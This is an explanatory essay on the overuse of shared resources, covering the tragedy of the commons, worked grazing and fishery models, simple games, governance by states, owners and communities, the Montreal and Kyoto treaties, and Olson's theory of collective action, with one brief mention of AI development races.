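# Shared resources with no one in charge, and the comparison with AI development races

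## How a shared resource is overused when nobody is in charge of it

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, grazing land or underground water, is one that shrinks with use and is hard to keep people out of. When many people use such a resource and nobody governs it, each person's best individual choice can lead to a result that is worse for everyone than one they could reach together. This is a collective action problem. When it involves a shared resource, it is better known as "the tragedy of the commons", from the title of a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin.

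*Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* cites United Nations data showing that about one in four of the world's fisheries collapsed between 1950 and 2000, and names the crash of the Peruvian anchoveta fishery in the early 1970s as one of the best-known cases. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book textbook, applies the same reasoning to companies and states that compete to develop artificial intelligence. How well it applies there depends on details that are easiest to see in examples about cattle and fishing boats.

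### Which things people can overuse

A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others. Once one boat has landed a cod, for example, no other boat can. A good is excludable when someone can, at reasonable cost, keep others from using it. A good can have both properties, only one of them, or neither, which gives four types of good.

| | Easy to keep people out | Hard to keep people out |
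|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: food, clothes, a flat | Common-pool resource: a fish stock, a shared pasture |
| **Use leaves no less for others** | Club good: an uncrowded members' golf course | Public good: national defence, clean air, a lighthouse |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of national defence, where Sally's share takes nothing from Bob's and she cannot stop him from enjoying it. Using a public good therefore doesn't wear it out, but it is hard to get people to pay for one, such as defence or a lighthouse, because those who contribute nothing still benefit. Free riding means enjoying what others pay for or preserve without contributing. It also happens with common-pool resources, as when a fisher ignores the closed season and benefits from the restraint of those who observe it. But each user of a common-pool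 resource also leaves less for the others, so overuse can ruin a fishery.

Neither property is fixed. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022), on the work of the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, stresses that both are matters of degree and depend on current technology and institutions. For example, a cheap fence lets an owner close off grassland that was once open. *Market successes and failures*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives the example of polio, which people could not protect themselves from until there was a vaccine.

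A resource is open access if anyone may use it and no one governs it. A village pasture with a limit on each family's cattle and a fine for breaking it may be as hard to fence as an ungoverned one, but it is not open access, because the village governs its use. Textbooks differ on what counts as a "common-pool resource". CORE Econ uses the term only for resources that a community shares and can close to outsiders. The wider sense in the table, which goes back to the Ostroms, includes a fish stock whether or not anyone looks after it.

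### Lloyd's cattle

In an 1833 lecture on population, William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, asked, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" He also asked why the common was so bare compared with the enclosed fields next to it. Simon Fairlie quotes the passage in a history of English enclosure for the magazine The Land (2009).

His answer compares two farmers. The first has his own field, with just enough grass for the cattle already in it. If he adds a cow, she eats grass his other cattle would have eaten, so he gains nothing. The second farmer adds a cow to a common. She also eats grass that other cattle would have eaten, but most of those cattle belong to his neighbours, so he keeps all of the gain from the new cow and bears only a small part of the loss.

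Economists now call the neighbours' part of the loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the person who acts. *Crossing scales, crossing disciplines*, an article on global environmental problems, describes a world in which people bear "neither the full costs, nor the full benefits" of what they do. For example, a farmer who keeps a cow off the common leaves grass for everyone, and other people's cattle eat most of it.

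### The pasture in numbers

Suppose each animal on a pasture is worth 120 minus the total number of animals there. A lone animal is worth 119. With 100 animals, each is thin and worth 20, and with 120, they are all worthless. For simplicity, the animals cost nothing to buy or feed, and herds can include fractions of an animal.

If there are *T* animals on the pasture, together they are worth *T* × (120 − *T*). The two factors always add up to 120, so their product is largest when they are equal, at *T* = 60. A single owner of the pasture would therefore keep 60 animals, worth 60 each and 3,600 in total.

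Suppose two herders share the pasture and start at this best total, with 30 animals each and an income of 1,800 each. If one of them adds a thirty-first animal, it will be worth 59 but will lower the value of each of his other 30 by 1, so he gains 29. His neighbour loses 30. Together they are worse off by 1, but he adds the animal because his own income rises. She has the same incentive, so she adds one too.

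They do eventually stop. A herder with *x* animals earns *x* × (120 − *T*). One more animal brings in roughly 120 − *T* and takes roughly *x* off the value of the rest of the herd, so it pays to go on adding until

*x* = 120 − *T*.

(Setting the derivative of the herder's income to zero gives the same condition.) With *n* herders, every one of them faces that condition, so all the herds are the same size and *T* = *n* × (120 − *T*). Solving for the total gives

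*T* = 120*n* / (*n* + 1).

With two herders, the total is 80 animals, 40 each. Each animal is worth 40, so each herder earns 1,600. A herder who added one animal would have 41 worth 39 each and earn 1,599. A herder who sold one would have 39 worth 41 each and also earn 1,599. This is a Nash equilibrium (after the mathematician John Nash), a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only his or her own choice. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome, and here both herders would earn 200 more with 30 animals each, but neither can bring that about alone.

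| Herders | Total animals | Animals per herder | Income per herder | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 110 | 10 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 119 | 119 | 1 | 1 | 119 |

As *n* grows, the total rises towards 120 and the value of the whole pasture falls towards zero. This happens because each herder in a larger group has a smaller herd, so he loses less when an extra animal lowers the value of the others. If five herders keep the best total, with 12 animals each, a thirteenth animal brings one of them 59 and reduces the value of his other 12 by 1 each. He gains 47, compared with 29 for the herder with one neighbour, while the other four herders lose 48 between them.

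The loss grows with the number of herders. Two herders forgo a ninth of what the pasture could yield, and eleven forgo more than two-thirds. Nobody in the example adds cattle without limit. Fairlie objects to the tragic version of the story because a farmer who kept adding stock would at some point do better to invest elsewhere, and because few farmers before industrial times could have fed large herds through the winter. Both points are fair, and they would make herders stop sooner. But the herders in this example stop of their own accord and still waste much of the pasture, because each stops at the number of cattle that suits their own herd.

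If one of the five herders at equilibrium cuts her herd from 20 animals to 12, her share of the best total, the grass she frees makes it profitable for the others to expand from 20 animals to 21.6 each. She has removed eight animals, but the total on the pasture falls by only 1.6. Her income drops from 400 to about 259, while each of the others' rises to about 467. Two United States fisheries biologists saw the same thing among the salmon canners of Alaska in 1919. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes their report that whatever fish one canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

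Some of this depends on the straight line from 120 down to zero, but less than one might think. *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource* (Gros, 2023) analyzes a family of such models, including a straight-line one that Elinor Ostrom used in laboratory experiments and that reduces to the pasture formula when costs are zero. If users cooperate, each one's share shrinks in proportion to the number of users. Without cooperation, a typical user's payoff shrinks with the square of that number, so with ten times as many users, a typical user gets about a hundredth as much. In the paper's simulation of 18 users, the combined payoff was 0.040 without cooperation and 0.231 with it.

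The assumption that herders are identical is a stronger one. When Gros added one user with much lower costs to the simulation, that user earned more than the fifteen others who stayed in business combined. An open resource may therefore impoverish most of its users while providing a good living for someone, who then has little reason to want it changed. The result also does not hold where large users have steeply falling costs, because newcomers then cannot enter and a few established users keep the resource to themselves.

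### Gordon's fishery

The pasture with 119 herders, each owning one animal worth 1, resembles what the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon thought he saw in the fishing ports of the Atlantic coast. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024), Gordon came to the question through fieldwork in the summer of 1951, when he surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for a government board. Catches had not risen in years, though the number of traps and fishermen had grown considerably, and the fishermen were poor. The pattern was particularly clear in the lobster fishery.

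Theory followed in 1953, and its famous version came a year later. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means the value of the catch minus all the costs of catching it, including an ordinary wage for the crew. A rich fishing ground should yield plenty of it. Gordon's explanation is that people deciding whether to join a fishery look at the average catch per boat, since that is what a new boat can expect. The marginal catch, which is what the new boat adds to the total, is smaller because other boats would have caught some of its fish. Boats keep joining until the average catch is worth only as much as a boat's costs, which leaves no rent.

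In Gordon's model, the fish population falls as the catch rises, and the catch depends on both the population and the amount of fishing. With illustrative numbers, his equations give a fleet of *E* boats a catch worth 400*E* / (100 + *E*), where each boat costs 1 to run. A hundred boats then catch fish worth 200 at a cost of 100, leaving a surplus, or rent, of 100, which is the largest possible. But each boat earns 2 and costs only 1, so more arrive. Entry stops at 300 boats, when the catch is worth 300 and costs 300. Tripling the fleet has raised the catch by only half and eliminated the rent. The last boat to arrive covers its cost, but only about a quarter of its catch adds to the total, and the rest is fish the other boats would have caught.

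The rent can be lost without the fish dying out. The fishery in the example could go on landing 300 forever while earning the people who work it nothing beyond their wages. This economic loss is different from the depletion that worries biologists, though heavy fishing of this sort can also destroy a stock. The rent disappears completely only if the boats are alike. According to Karpoff, later economists showed that part of the value survives when some fishers have lower costs than others, which fits the low-cost user in Gros's simulation.

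In his title, Gordon called a fishery that anyone could enter "common property", and other economists did the same. In the 1970s Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained that the profession had confused common property with a free-for-all. They argued that common-property institutions had managed natural resources usefully since before recorded history. Gordon's argument is about open access, and it holds for a resource that no one governs, whatever the law calls it.

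### Two games

A herder can choose any herd size, but the logic is clear even if the two herders on the pasture can choose only 30 or 40 animals. If both keep 30, they earn 1,800 each, and if both keep 40, they earn 1,600 each. If one keeps 40 while the other keeps 30, the first earns 2,000 and the second 1,500. A game with this ranking of outcomes is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately and tempt to inform on each other. The table uses smaller numbers to make the game easier to read, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

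| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by taking and 3 by holding back. If B takes, A gets 1 by taking and nothing by holding back. A therefore gains 1 by taking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both take and each gets 1. This is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer the outcome where they both hold back and get 3 each.

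Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A still does better by taking, so trust does not solve the problem. Exchanging promises does not solve it either, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. Changing the payoffs does help. A fine of 2 for taking would leave a lone taker with 2, less than the 3 for holding back. If both took, each would end up with −1, when either could have had 0 by holding back. Any fine larger than 1 makes holding back the better choice in both cases, provided that somebody is there to impose it.

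The second game, the stag hunt, looks similar to the first but works differently. It is named after a situation in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A takes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two households, A and B, share a well that turns salty if either pumps too hard. Neither wants to spoil it. If B is careful, A does best by being careful too, for a payoff of 4 rather than the 3 it would get by pumping hard. But if B is going to ruin the well, A does better by filling some barrels while the water is fresh, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both pump hard. Once the households are in the bad equilibrium, it is as stable as the good one.

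Here A does need to guess what B will do. If *p* is the probability that B will hold back, holding back earns A 4*p* on average, and taking earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better on average only when *p* is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 3*p* + 1 for taking, so taking is better whatever the value of *p*. Two households that want the same thing may still wreck the well because each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

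The remedy is assurance, which means each household has good grounds to expect restraint from the other. This requires no fine or sacrifice. Promises may not be quite enough, though. A household that intends to pump hard gets 3 instead of 2 if its neighbour is careful, so it would promise to be careful anyway. A meter on the well that both can read gives better assurance than a promise.

The outcome depends on what each person gets by taking while the other holds back, and people can misjudge that payoff, especially the other person's. A household with stag hunt payoffs may suspect that its neighbour has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will pump hard whatever the household does. If it thinks the chance of this is more than one in three, its best choice is to pump first.

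## Three answers to who should look after it: the state, an owner or the users

Two herders end up with 40 animals each, though both would be better off with 30 each, and neither can fix this alone. A government could limit their grazing, a single owner could take over the pasture, or the herders could make and enforce their own rules. All three approaches have able defenders and a long record of trials.

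### The state

Garrett Hardin first gave his 1968 essay as a talk to fellow scientists, and its main subject was population growth. He thought parents were like Lloyd's second farmer, because they have the joy of another child while the whole population shares the burden. He also explains why asking people to hold back doesn't work.

One of Hardin's reasons is that an appeal to conscience weeds out the people who respond to it. If considerate couples have fewer children, and children take after their parents, each generation will contain fewer considerate people. On a pasture the argument holds even without heredity, because a herder who cuts back gets poorer while her neighbours use the grass she leaves. Hardin also thought such appeals put people in an impossible position, because they suspect that others will blame them if they ignore the appeal and think them fools if they obey it. In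 a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he added that a single selfish user is enough to start the decline, because some of the others stop holding back once they see that they are losing by it.

Hardin therefore called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which includes ordinary measures such as taxes and parking meters. *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1998) gives the example of bank robbery. Hardin might like to rob banks, but he doesn't want other people to, so he joins them in passing a law that stops everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could likewise vote for a fine on taking without becoming any less selfish.

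The English economist Arthur Pigou had already described one form this coercion could take. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. His examples of a gap between the two include a landowner whose rabbits overrun the next farm and a factory that spoils a residential street. The people harmed have no contract with the person who harms them, so changing contract terms won't help. But the state can tax activities that harm others and subsidize those that benefit them.

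On the pasture with two herders, the right tax is 30 per animal, which is what an extra animal costs the neighbour when each has 30. The thirty-first animal used to bring its owner a gain of 29. Now it brings him a loss of 1, so he doesn't buy it. With *n* herders sharing the best total of 60 animals, an extra animal lowers the value of every animal in the other herds by 1, so the tax has to equal the number of animals in those herds:

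tax per animal = 60 × (*n* − 1) / *n*.

That comes to 48 with five herders and just over 59 with a hundred.

The tax makes the herders poorer unless they get the money back. Each herder pays 900 and keeps 900, compared with the 1,600 he earned when nobody governed the pasture. If the state returns 900 to each of them, both end up with 1,800. The refund has to be a fixed sum, because one that grew with a herder's own tax bill would cancel part of the tax.

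The authority also has to know a good deal about the pasture to set the right tax. The two herders' animals are worth 3,200 in total with no tax and 3,600 with the best tax, which is 30. A tax of 15 still achieves most of that gain, since the herders keep 70 animals worth 3,500. A tax of 60, twice the best rate, leaves only 40 animals worth 3,200, the same total as with no tax.

To use fines, the state needs to know who did what. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) used a game to show how easily mistakes make fines ineffective. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 2 for taking, an inspector judges each player correctly with probability *q*. When he is wrong, he fines a player who held back or lets off one who took. Taking brings in 1 more than holding back, but it raises the expected fine from 2(1 − *q*) to 2*q*. The increase exceeds the extra 1 only if *q* is above three-quarters.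 If the inspector is right seven times in ten, the players face the same dilemma as before and also pay fines.

Governments have a mixed record. Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, collected assessments of stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch, and found that these stocks were growing on average. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was about three times as high and fish were about half as abundant. Some of the difference may be due to wealth, since richer countries do most of the assessing. In Nepal, by contrast, state control made things worse. The government nationalized the country's forests in 1957, including many that villagers had looked after, but it had too few staff to guard them. Villagers who had lost their rights had little reason to protect the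 trees, and much of the forest became open access in practice. In the late 1970s the government began to hand forests back to local groups.

Thirty years after his essay, Hardin accepted that its biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He now said that he and Lloyd had described only commons where people help themselves, and that a managed commons might succeed or fail under either socialism or private enterprise. This concession leaves an argument for having rules, but not for having the state make them. He still thought ruin was inevitable without management, a stronger claim than the models in the previous section support, since boats in Gordon's overcrowded fishery can keep catching fish forever. His two kinds of management also leave no obvious place for a village that runs its own pasture.

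### An owner

A sole owner of the pasture keeps 60 animals without any tax or fine, because he bears the whole loss from each extra one. The economist Harold Demsetz added two more arguments for ownership in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). The first is that an owner can sell the land, and buyers pay for what it will yield. An owner who ruins it therefore loses money now, even if the damage would only show after his death. People who use an ungoverned resource have no such reason to think about later generations.

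Ownership also makes bargains simpler. Demsetz imagines a farmer who wants to stop someone from building a dam on land that everyone may use. The builder is willing to stop if the farmer pays him, but he can't guarantee that nobody else will build one, so the farmer would have to make a deal with everyone. If the land had an owner, the farmer would only need a deal with the owner.

Keeping other people out takes effort, however, and Demsetz argued that property rights develop when the gains from them outgrow the burdens. His main evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnais, who hunted in the forests around Quebec. A Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them recorded nothing like private hunting land. People then hunted mainly to feed and clothe their own families, and one family's hunting had little effect on the others. The fur trade made beavers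 more valuable and increased hunting. By the early eighteenth century families were claiming territories, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests. No such rights developed on the south-western plains, where no animal had comparable commercial value and herds wandered over great distances.

The timing fits Demsetz's theory well, but it doesn't show that ownership saved the beaver. The rights had a large gap, because a starving hunter could kill and eat another family's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. Farther west, Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, found that beaver declined around two Hudson's Bay Company posts in the eighteenth century as fur prices rose. Even a secure owner may choose to run a resource down. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that if a whale population grows by 2 per cent a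 year and money in the bank earns 5 per cent, its owner makes more by killing the whales and banking the proceeds.

Demsetz's comparison also favours ownership from the start, because he defined "communal ownership" as a right that every member of a community could exercise and nobody could restrict, which is open access within the community. He did consider whether members might agree to limit their use. He expected the costs of negotiating and policing such an agreement to be high, but did not estimate them.

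Nobody can fence off a school of cod, so a government that wants fishers to act like owners has to give them rights to part of the catch. Under catch shares, officials set a total catch for the season and give each fisher a fixed percentage of it, which he can often sell. He doesn't need to race the other boats, because his share will still be there next week. The share is also worth more when fish are plentiful, so he has a reason to support cautious limits. If the pasture worked this way, each herder would get 30 permits, and one who wanted a thirty-first animal would have to buy a permit from his neighbour.

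Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested the idea with records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than a tenth of its highest catch up to then. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries met that definition in 2003, and the rate among those with catch shares was about half that among the others.

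Because governments might have introduced catch shares mainly where fisheries were already healthy, the researchers also matched catch-share fisheries with others from the same ecosystem, genus or species. Among fisheries without catch shares, the proportion in collapse rose by about half a percentage point a year, and catch shares roughly cancelled out that annual rise. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9 per cent would have been in collapse by 2003.

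Later researchers found several problems with this result. A small catch can mean there are few fish, but it can also mean the limit is strict or demand has fallen. *Catch shares, fisheries, and ecological stewardship* (Essington, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2012) looked at estimates of the fish populations themselves in more than 150 fisheries. Catches and fishing rates were steadier under catch shares, but there was no effect on the total weight of fish in the sea.

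Fisheries with catch shares also have a limit on the total catch, whereas the comparison group included open-access fisheries with no limit. Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, pointed out that the limit could therefore explain the difference between the two groups. They also questioned a related finding that catches tripled in the two decades after catch shares began, following an initial cut of only about 20 per cent. In standard models of fish populations, a cut that small doesn't normally lead to such a large recovery. Fisheries often improve their catch reporting when they introduce catch shares, which could account for much of the apparent increase.

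Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, tried more carefully to isolate the effect of quotas, using five decades of data on 800 species. They found that fisheries that later adopted quotas had already been developing differently from the rest, which undermines a simple before-and-after comparison. They adjusted for this and, as a further check, used countries' adoption of quotas in other areas, such as forests and pollution, to predict which fisheries would get them. Quotas reduced the probability of collapse by about 7 to 8 per cent on average. The benefit took a decade to appear and reached 21 per cent after 26 years. It was larger where fishers could sell their quotas and where the law protected property well. For the few fisheries with direct estimates of fish numbers, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

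Catch shares probably make fisheries less likely to collapse, but the effect is slow, and there is little evidence that they leave more fish in the sea. They are also hardly an alternative to the state, since a government has to set the total catch, hand out the shares and keep out boats that have none.

### The users

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom described communities that had done for centuries what Demsetz expected to be too costly. One of them is Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families there own their fields and hay meadows but share the high pastures where their cattle spend the summer. Rules the villagers wrote down in 1483 gave outsiders who bought land in the village no right to use the shared pastures. A rule from 1517 barred families from sending up more cows than they could feed through the winter.

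The winter rule is easy to apply. Neighbours can see how much hay a family has, and an official can count its cows as they leave for the mountain. In Törbel the official could fine anyone who sent too many and keep half the money, so he had a reason to count carefully. The rule also stopped families from buying cattle in spring and selling them in autumn. People who used the pasture had to help maintain it, and they voted on changes to the rules. But the system left some people worse off, mostly outsiders and young villagers who had to leave to make a living.

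Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, also had rules for its fishery, but they didn't prevent overcrowding. The villagers fished with beach seines, long nets that a crew of about eight hauls ashore. Only a few nets could be in the water at once, so their owners followed a detailed rota that gave each net a turn at the best places and times. People generally kept to the rota, but they had no effective limit on the number of nets.

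When better transport raised the price of fish in the 1940s, villagers began to build more nets. An extra net added hardly any fish to the total catch, but it gave its owners a place in the rota and made everybody else wait longer. Most of the owners' gain therefore came from their neighbours, as with the extra cow on Lloyd's common. By the early 1970s there were about a hundred nets, and each was in the water only a few times a year. National regulations allowed a limit on nets, but villagers who wanted more used their political connections to stop officials from enforcing it.

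Ostrom compared cases like these and drew up eight "design principles", most of which the long-lasting systems had in common:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people must contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
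5. A first offence brings a light penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones.
6. People have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups manage local matters and belong to bigger groups that manage what they share.

Törbel meets the first principle by excluding outsiders and the second with its winter rule. Mawelle's rota suited local conditions, but the village could not control who entered the fishery, and the authorities did not back its attempts to do so.

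Monitoring, the fourth principle, need not take much effort. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers share a set of named fishing spots, according to the SES Library, a collection of case studies. They draw lots for their starting places, and each then moves one spot along every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will notice at once if somebody else is there, and will complain. Kaivanto (2018) cautions that lotteries like this are not self-enforcing where some spots are far better than others.

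In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás examined 91 relevant studies and found that the evidence supported the principles well. They also split three of the principles in two. For example, they separated clear membership from clear borders, since a fishery can have the first without the second.

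This is good evidence that the principles and success go together, but weaker evidence about which causes which. Villagers who trust one another may find it easier both to appoint a guard and to avoid overgrazing the pasture. Researchers also don't choose the communities they study at random. Ostrom (1999) noted that some groups had never escaped their dilemmas.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

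Laboratory experiments can test for cause, because the researchers decide which groups get which rules. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) gave groups of eight students a shared investment that worked like the pasture. In the main version, each student had 25 tokens a round. A token in a private investment paid 5 cents. A token in the shared one paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group had put there.

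A group would gain the most over keeping all its tokens in the private investment if it put 36 into the shared one. At equilibrium it puts in 64, or eight each, and gets only about 40 per cent of the possible gain. Groups that could neither talk nor punish did worse, getting 21 per cent. One discussion raised the figure to 55 per cent and regular discussions raised it to 73, although nobody had to keep a promise. Talking should have changed nothing if the students had cared only about their own money and expected the same of everyone else.

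Punishment without discussion failed. Students who could pay a fee to fine each other did so often, sometimes in revenge. After the fees and fines, their groups kept only 9 per cent of the possible gain. Groups that talked once and chose to set up their own system of fines did best. They kept 90 per cent and rarely had to fine anyone. The researchers ran only a few groups under each set of rules, so the exact figures matter less than the large gaps between them.

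In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) got much better results from letting people punish each other without talking. In their public goods game, each member of a group of four had 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common pot. A token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor 0.6. If all four gave everything, each finished with 32. If one gave nothing while the others gave everything, that member finished with 44 and the others with 24.

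In half of the rounds, players could see what the others had given and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. The first penalty point cost 1 token and removed a tenth of the other player's earnings. In some sessions the groups changed every round, so players who punished someone could not expect to benefit if that person later gave more. They still punished low contributors. In these groups, players contributed on average under a fifth of their tokens without punishment and more than half with it. In groups that stayed together, the average rose from below 40 per cent without punishment to about 85 per cent with it. Punishment reduced the earnings of both players, so in the early rounds groups often had less money left than they would have had without it.

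Letting players punish each other does not work equally well everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with students in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, perhaps in revenge for earlier penalties. This was more common in societies where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

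These results fit the design principles fairly well, since Ostrom's long-lasting communities kept first penalties light, had ways to settle disputes and agreed in advance on what counted as an offence. But the experiments are limited because students who play for an hour or two bring few of the feuds, debts and friendships of a village. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, stress that whether a commons ends in tragedy depends on people's motives and the rules they live under.

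### When no state stands above the users

The villagers of Törbel could rely on Swiss law if a dispute escalated. Countries that share an atmosphere have no government above them, and a treaty binds only those that choose to join. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating. He thought the Montreal Protocol achieved this and the Kyoto Protocol did not.

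Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields life on earth from ultraviolet radiation. Members first promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and later agreed to phase them out. They also agreed not to trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. From 1990, richer members paid poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. Every country has since joined, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

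Barrett gave much of the credit to the trade restrictions, which have more force as more countries join. Suppose that a country gains 10 by staying out but loses 0.5 for every member it can no longer trade with. If there are 10 members, it is better off outside by 5. At 20 members it breaks even, and at 100 it is worse off outside by 40. The restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where nobody joins and another where everybody does and the restrictions don't have to be applied. The Montreal Protocol made the second equilibrium easier to reach because it would take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

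Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries agreed to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. The treaty included no trade restrictions. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, with an extra 30 per cent as a penalty, but it could hold out for an easier target in that period or leave the treaty. The United States never ratified it. Canada promised a 6 per cent cut, let its emissions rise well above the 1990 level and announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed in met their targets, though the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries had made this easier, and some bought credits from others.

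Better drafting might not have saved Kyoto, because cutting CFCs and cutting greenhouse gases had very different payoffs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued this in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The US government had estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country 21 billion dollars and bring it more than a trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs. One prominent estimate of Kyoto put the American cost at 325 billion dollars and the benefit at 12 billion. Economists now put the damage from climate change much higher, but American politicians had figures like these at the time. Trade restrictions would also have been harder to use. Few products contained CFCs, whereas making almost anything releases carbon dioxide, so a ban on trade with outsiders could have cost members more than they were willing to pay.

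In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol applied its rules to a climate problem by extending it to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. These chemicals do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment, agreed in Kigali, also restricts trade with countries that don't join. In 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. In 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with the support of American companies that made substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons.

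## Why each person waits for someone else to fix the problem

A limit on grazing would leave every herder on the crowded pasture better off. But someone has to propose the limit, persuade the others and raise money for a guard, and the herders who do none of this benefit just as much as those who do. A group can therefore agree on the problem and the remedy and still fail to adopt it.

### Large groups and small ones

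In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interested members of a large group won't organize to pursue a shared interest unless somebody forces them or offers them something extra. He was challenging the common assumption that a shared interest is enough to make people organize.

Olson quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people could not. Suppose each length of ditch costs 12 to dig. The first length is worth 40 to all the owners combined, and each further length is worth 5 less than the one before. The sixth is then worth 15 and the seventh only 10, so the owners as a group should dig six.

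If one person owns half the meadow, he gets half of each benefit. The first length brings him 20 and the fourth 12.5, but the fifth would bring him only 10, so he digs four lengths on his own and stops. If forty people own equal shares, even the first length is worth only 1 to each of them, so nobody digs.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to act alone, as the owner of half the meadow does. A privileged group will probably get some of what it wants, though usually less than it should. Its smaller members have little reason to help. Once the big owner has dug four lengths, a fifth length would cost 12 but bring only 5 to someone with a quarter of the meadow. The big owner therefore pays for the whole ditch, and the others get 65 from it without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

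With four equal owners, the first length is worth 10 to each, so none of them would dig it alone. But they are few enough to notice who isn't helping, and they may reach an agreement. Olson thought theory could not settle whether such a group would succeed. Among forty owners, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the others, and even getting everyone to a meeting takes more work.

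Large groups do sometimes organize, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to people who contribute or penalties that fall only on those who don't. His main example is the trade union. If a union wins higher wages, workers who never helped the union get them too. One study he cites found that often fewer than 5 per cent of a local union's members attended meetings. Yet when American law required a secret ballot before a union could make membership compulsory, unions won all but four of the first 664 votes, and more than 90 per cent of the workers voted in favour.

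Members of one machinists' union told researchers that attendance at meetings had dropped badly since the union stopped fining people who stayed away. Only 29 per cent were satisfied with the turnout. The researchers thought the members were inconsistent, because they could have solved the problem by going. Olson thought they were entirely rational, because each member was better off if the others went and could add very little by going himself.

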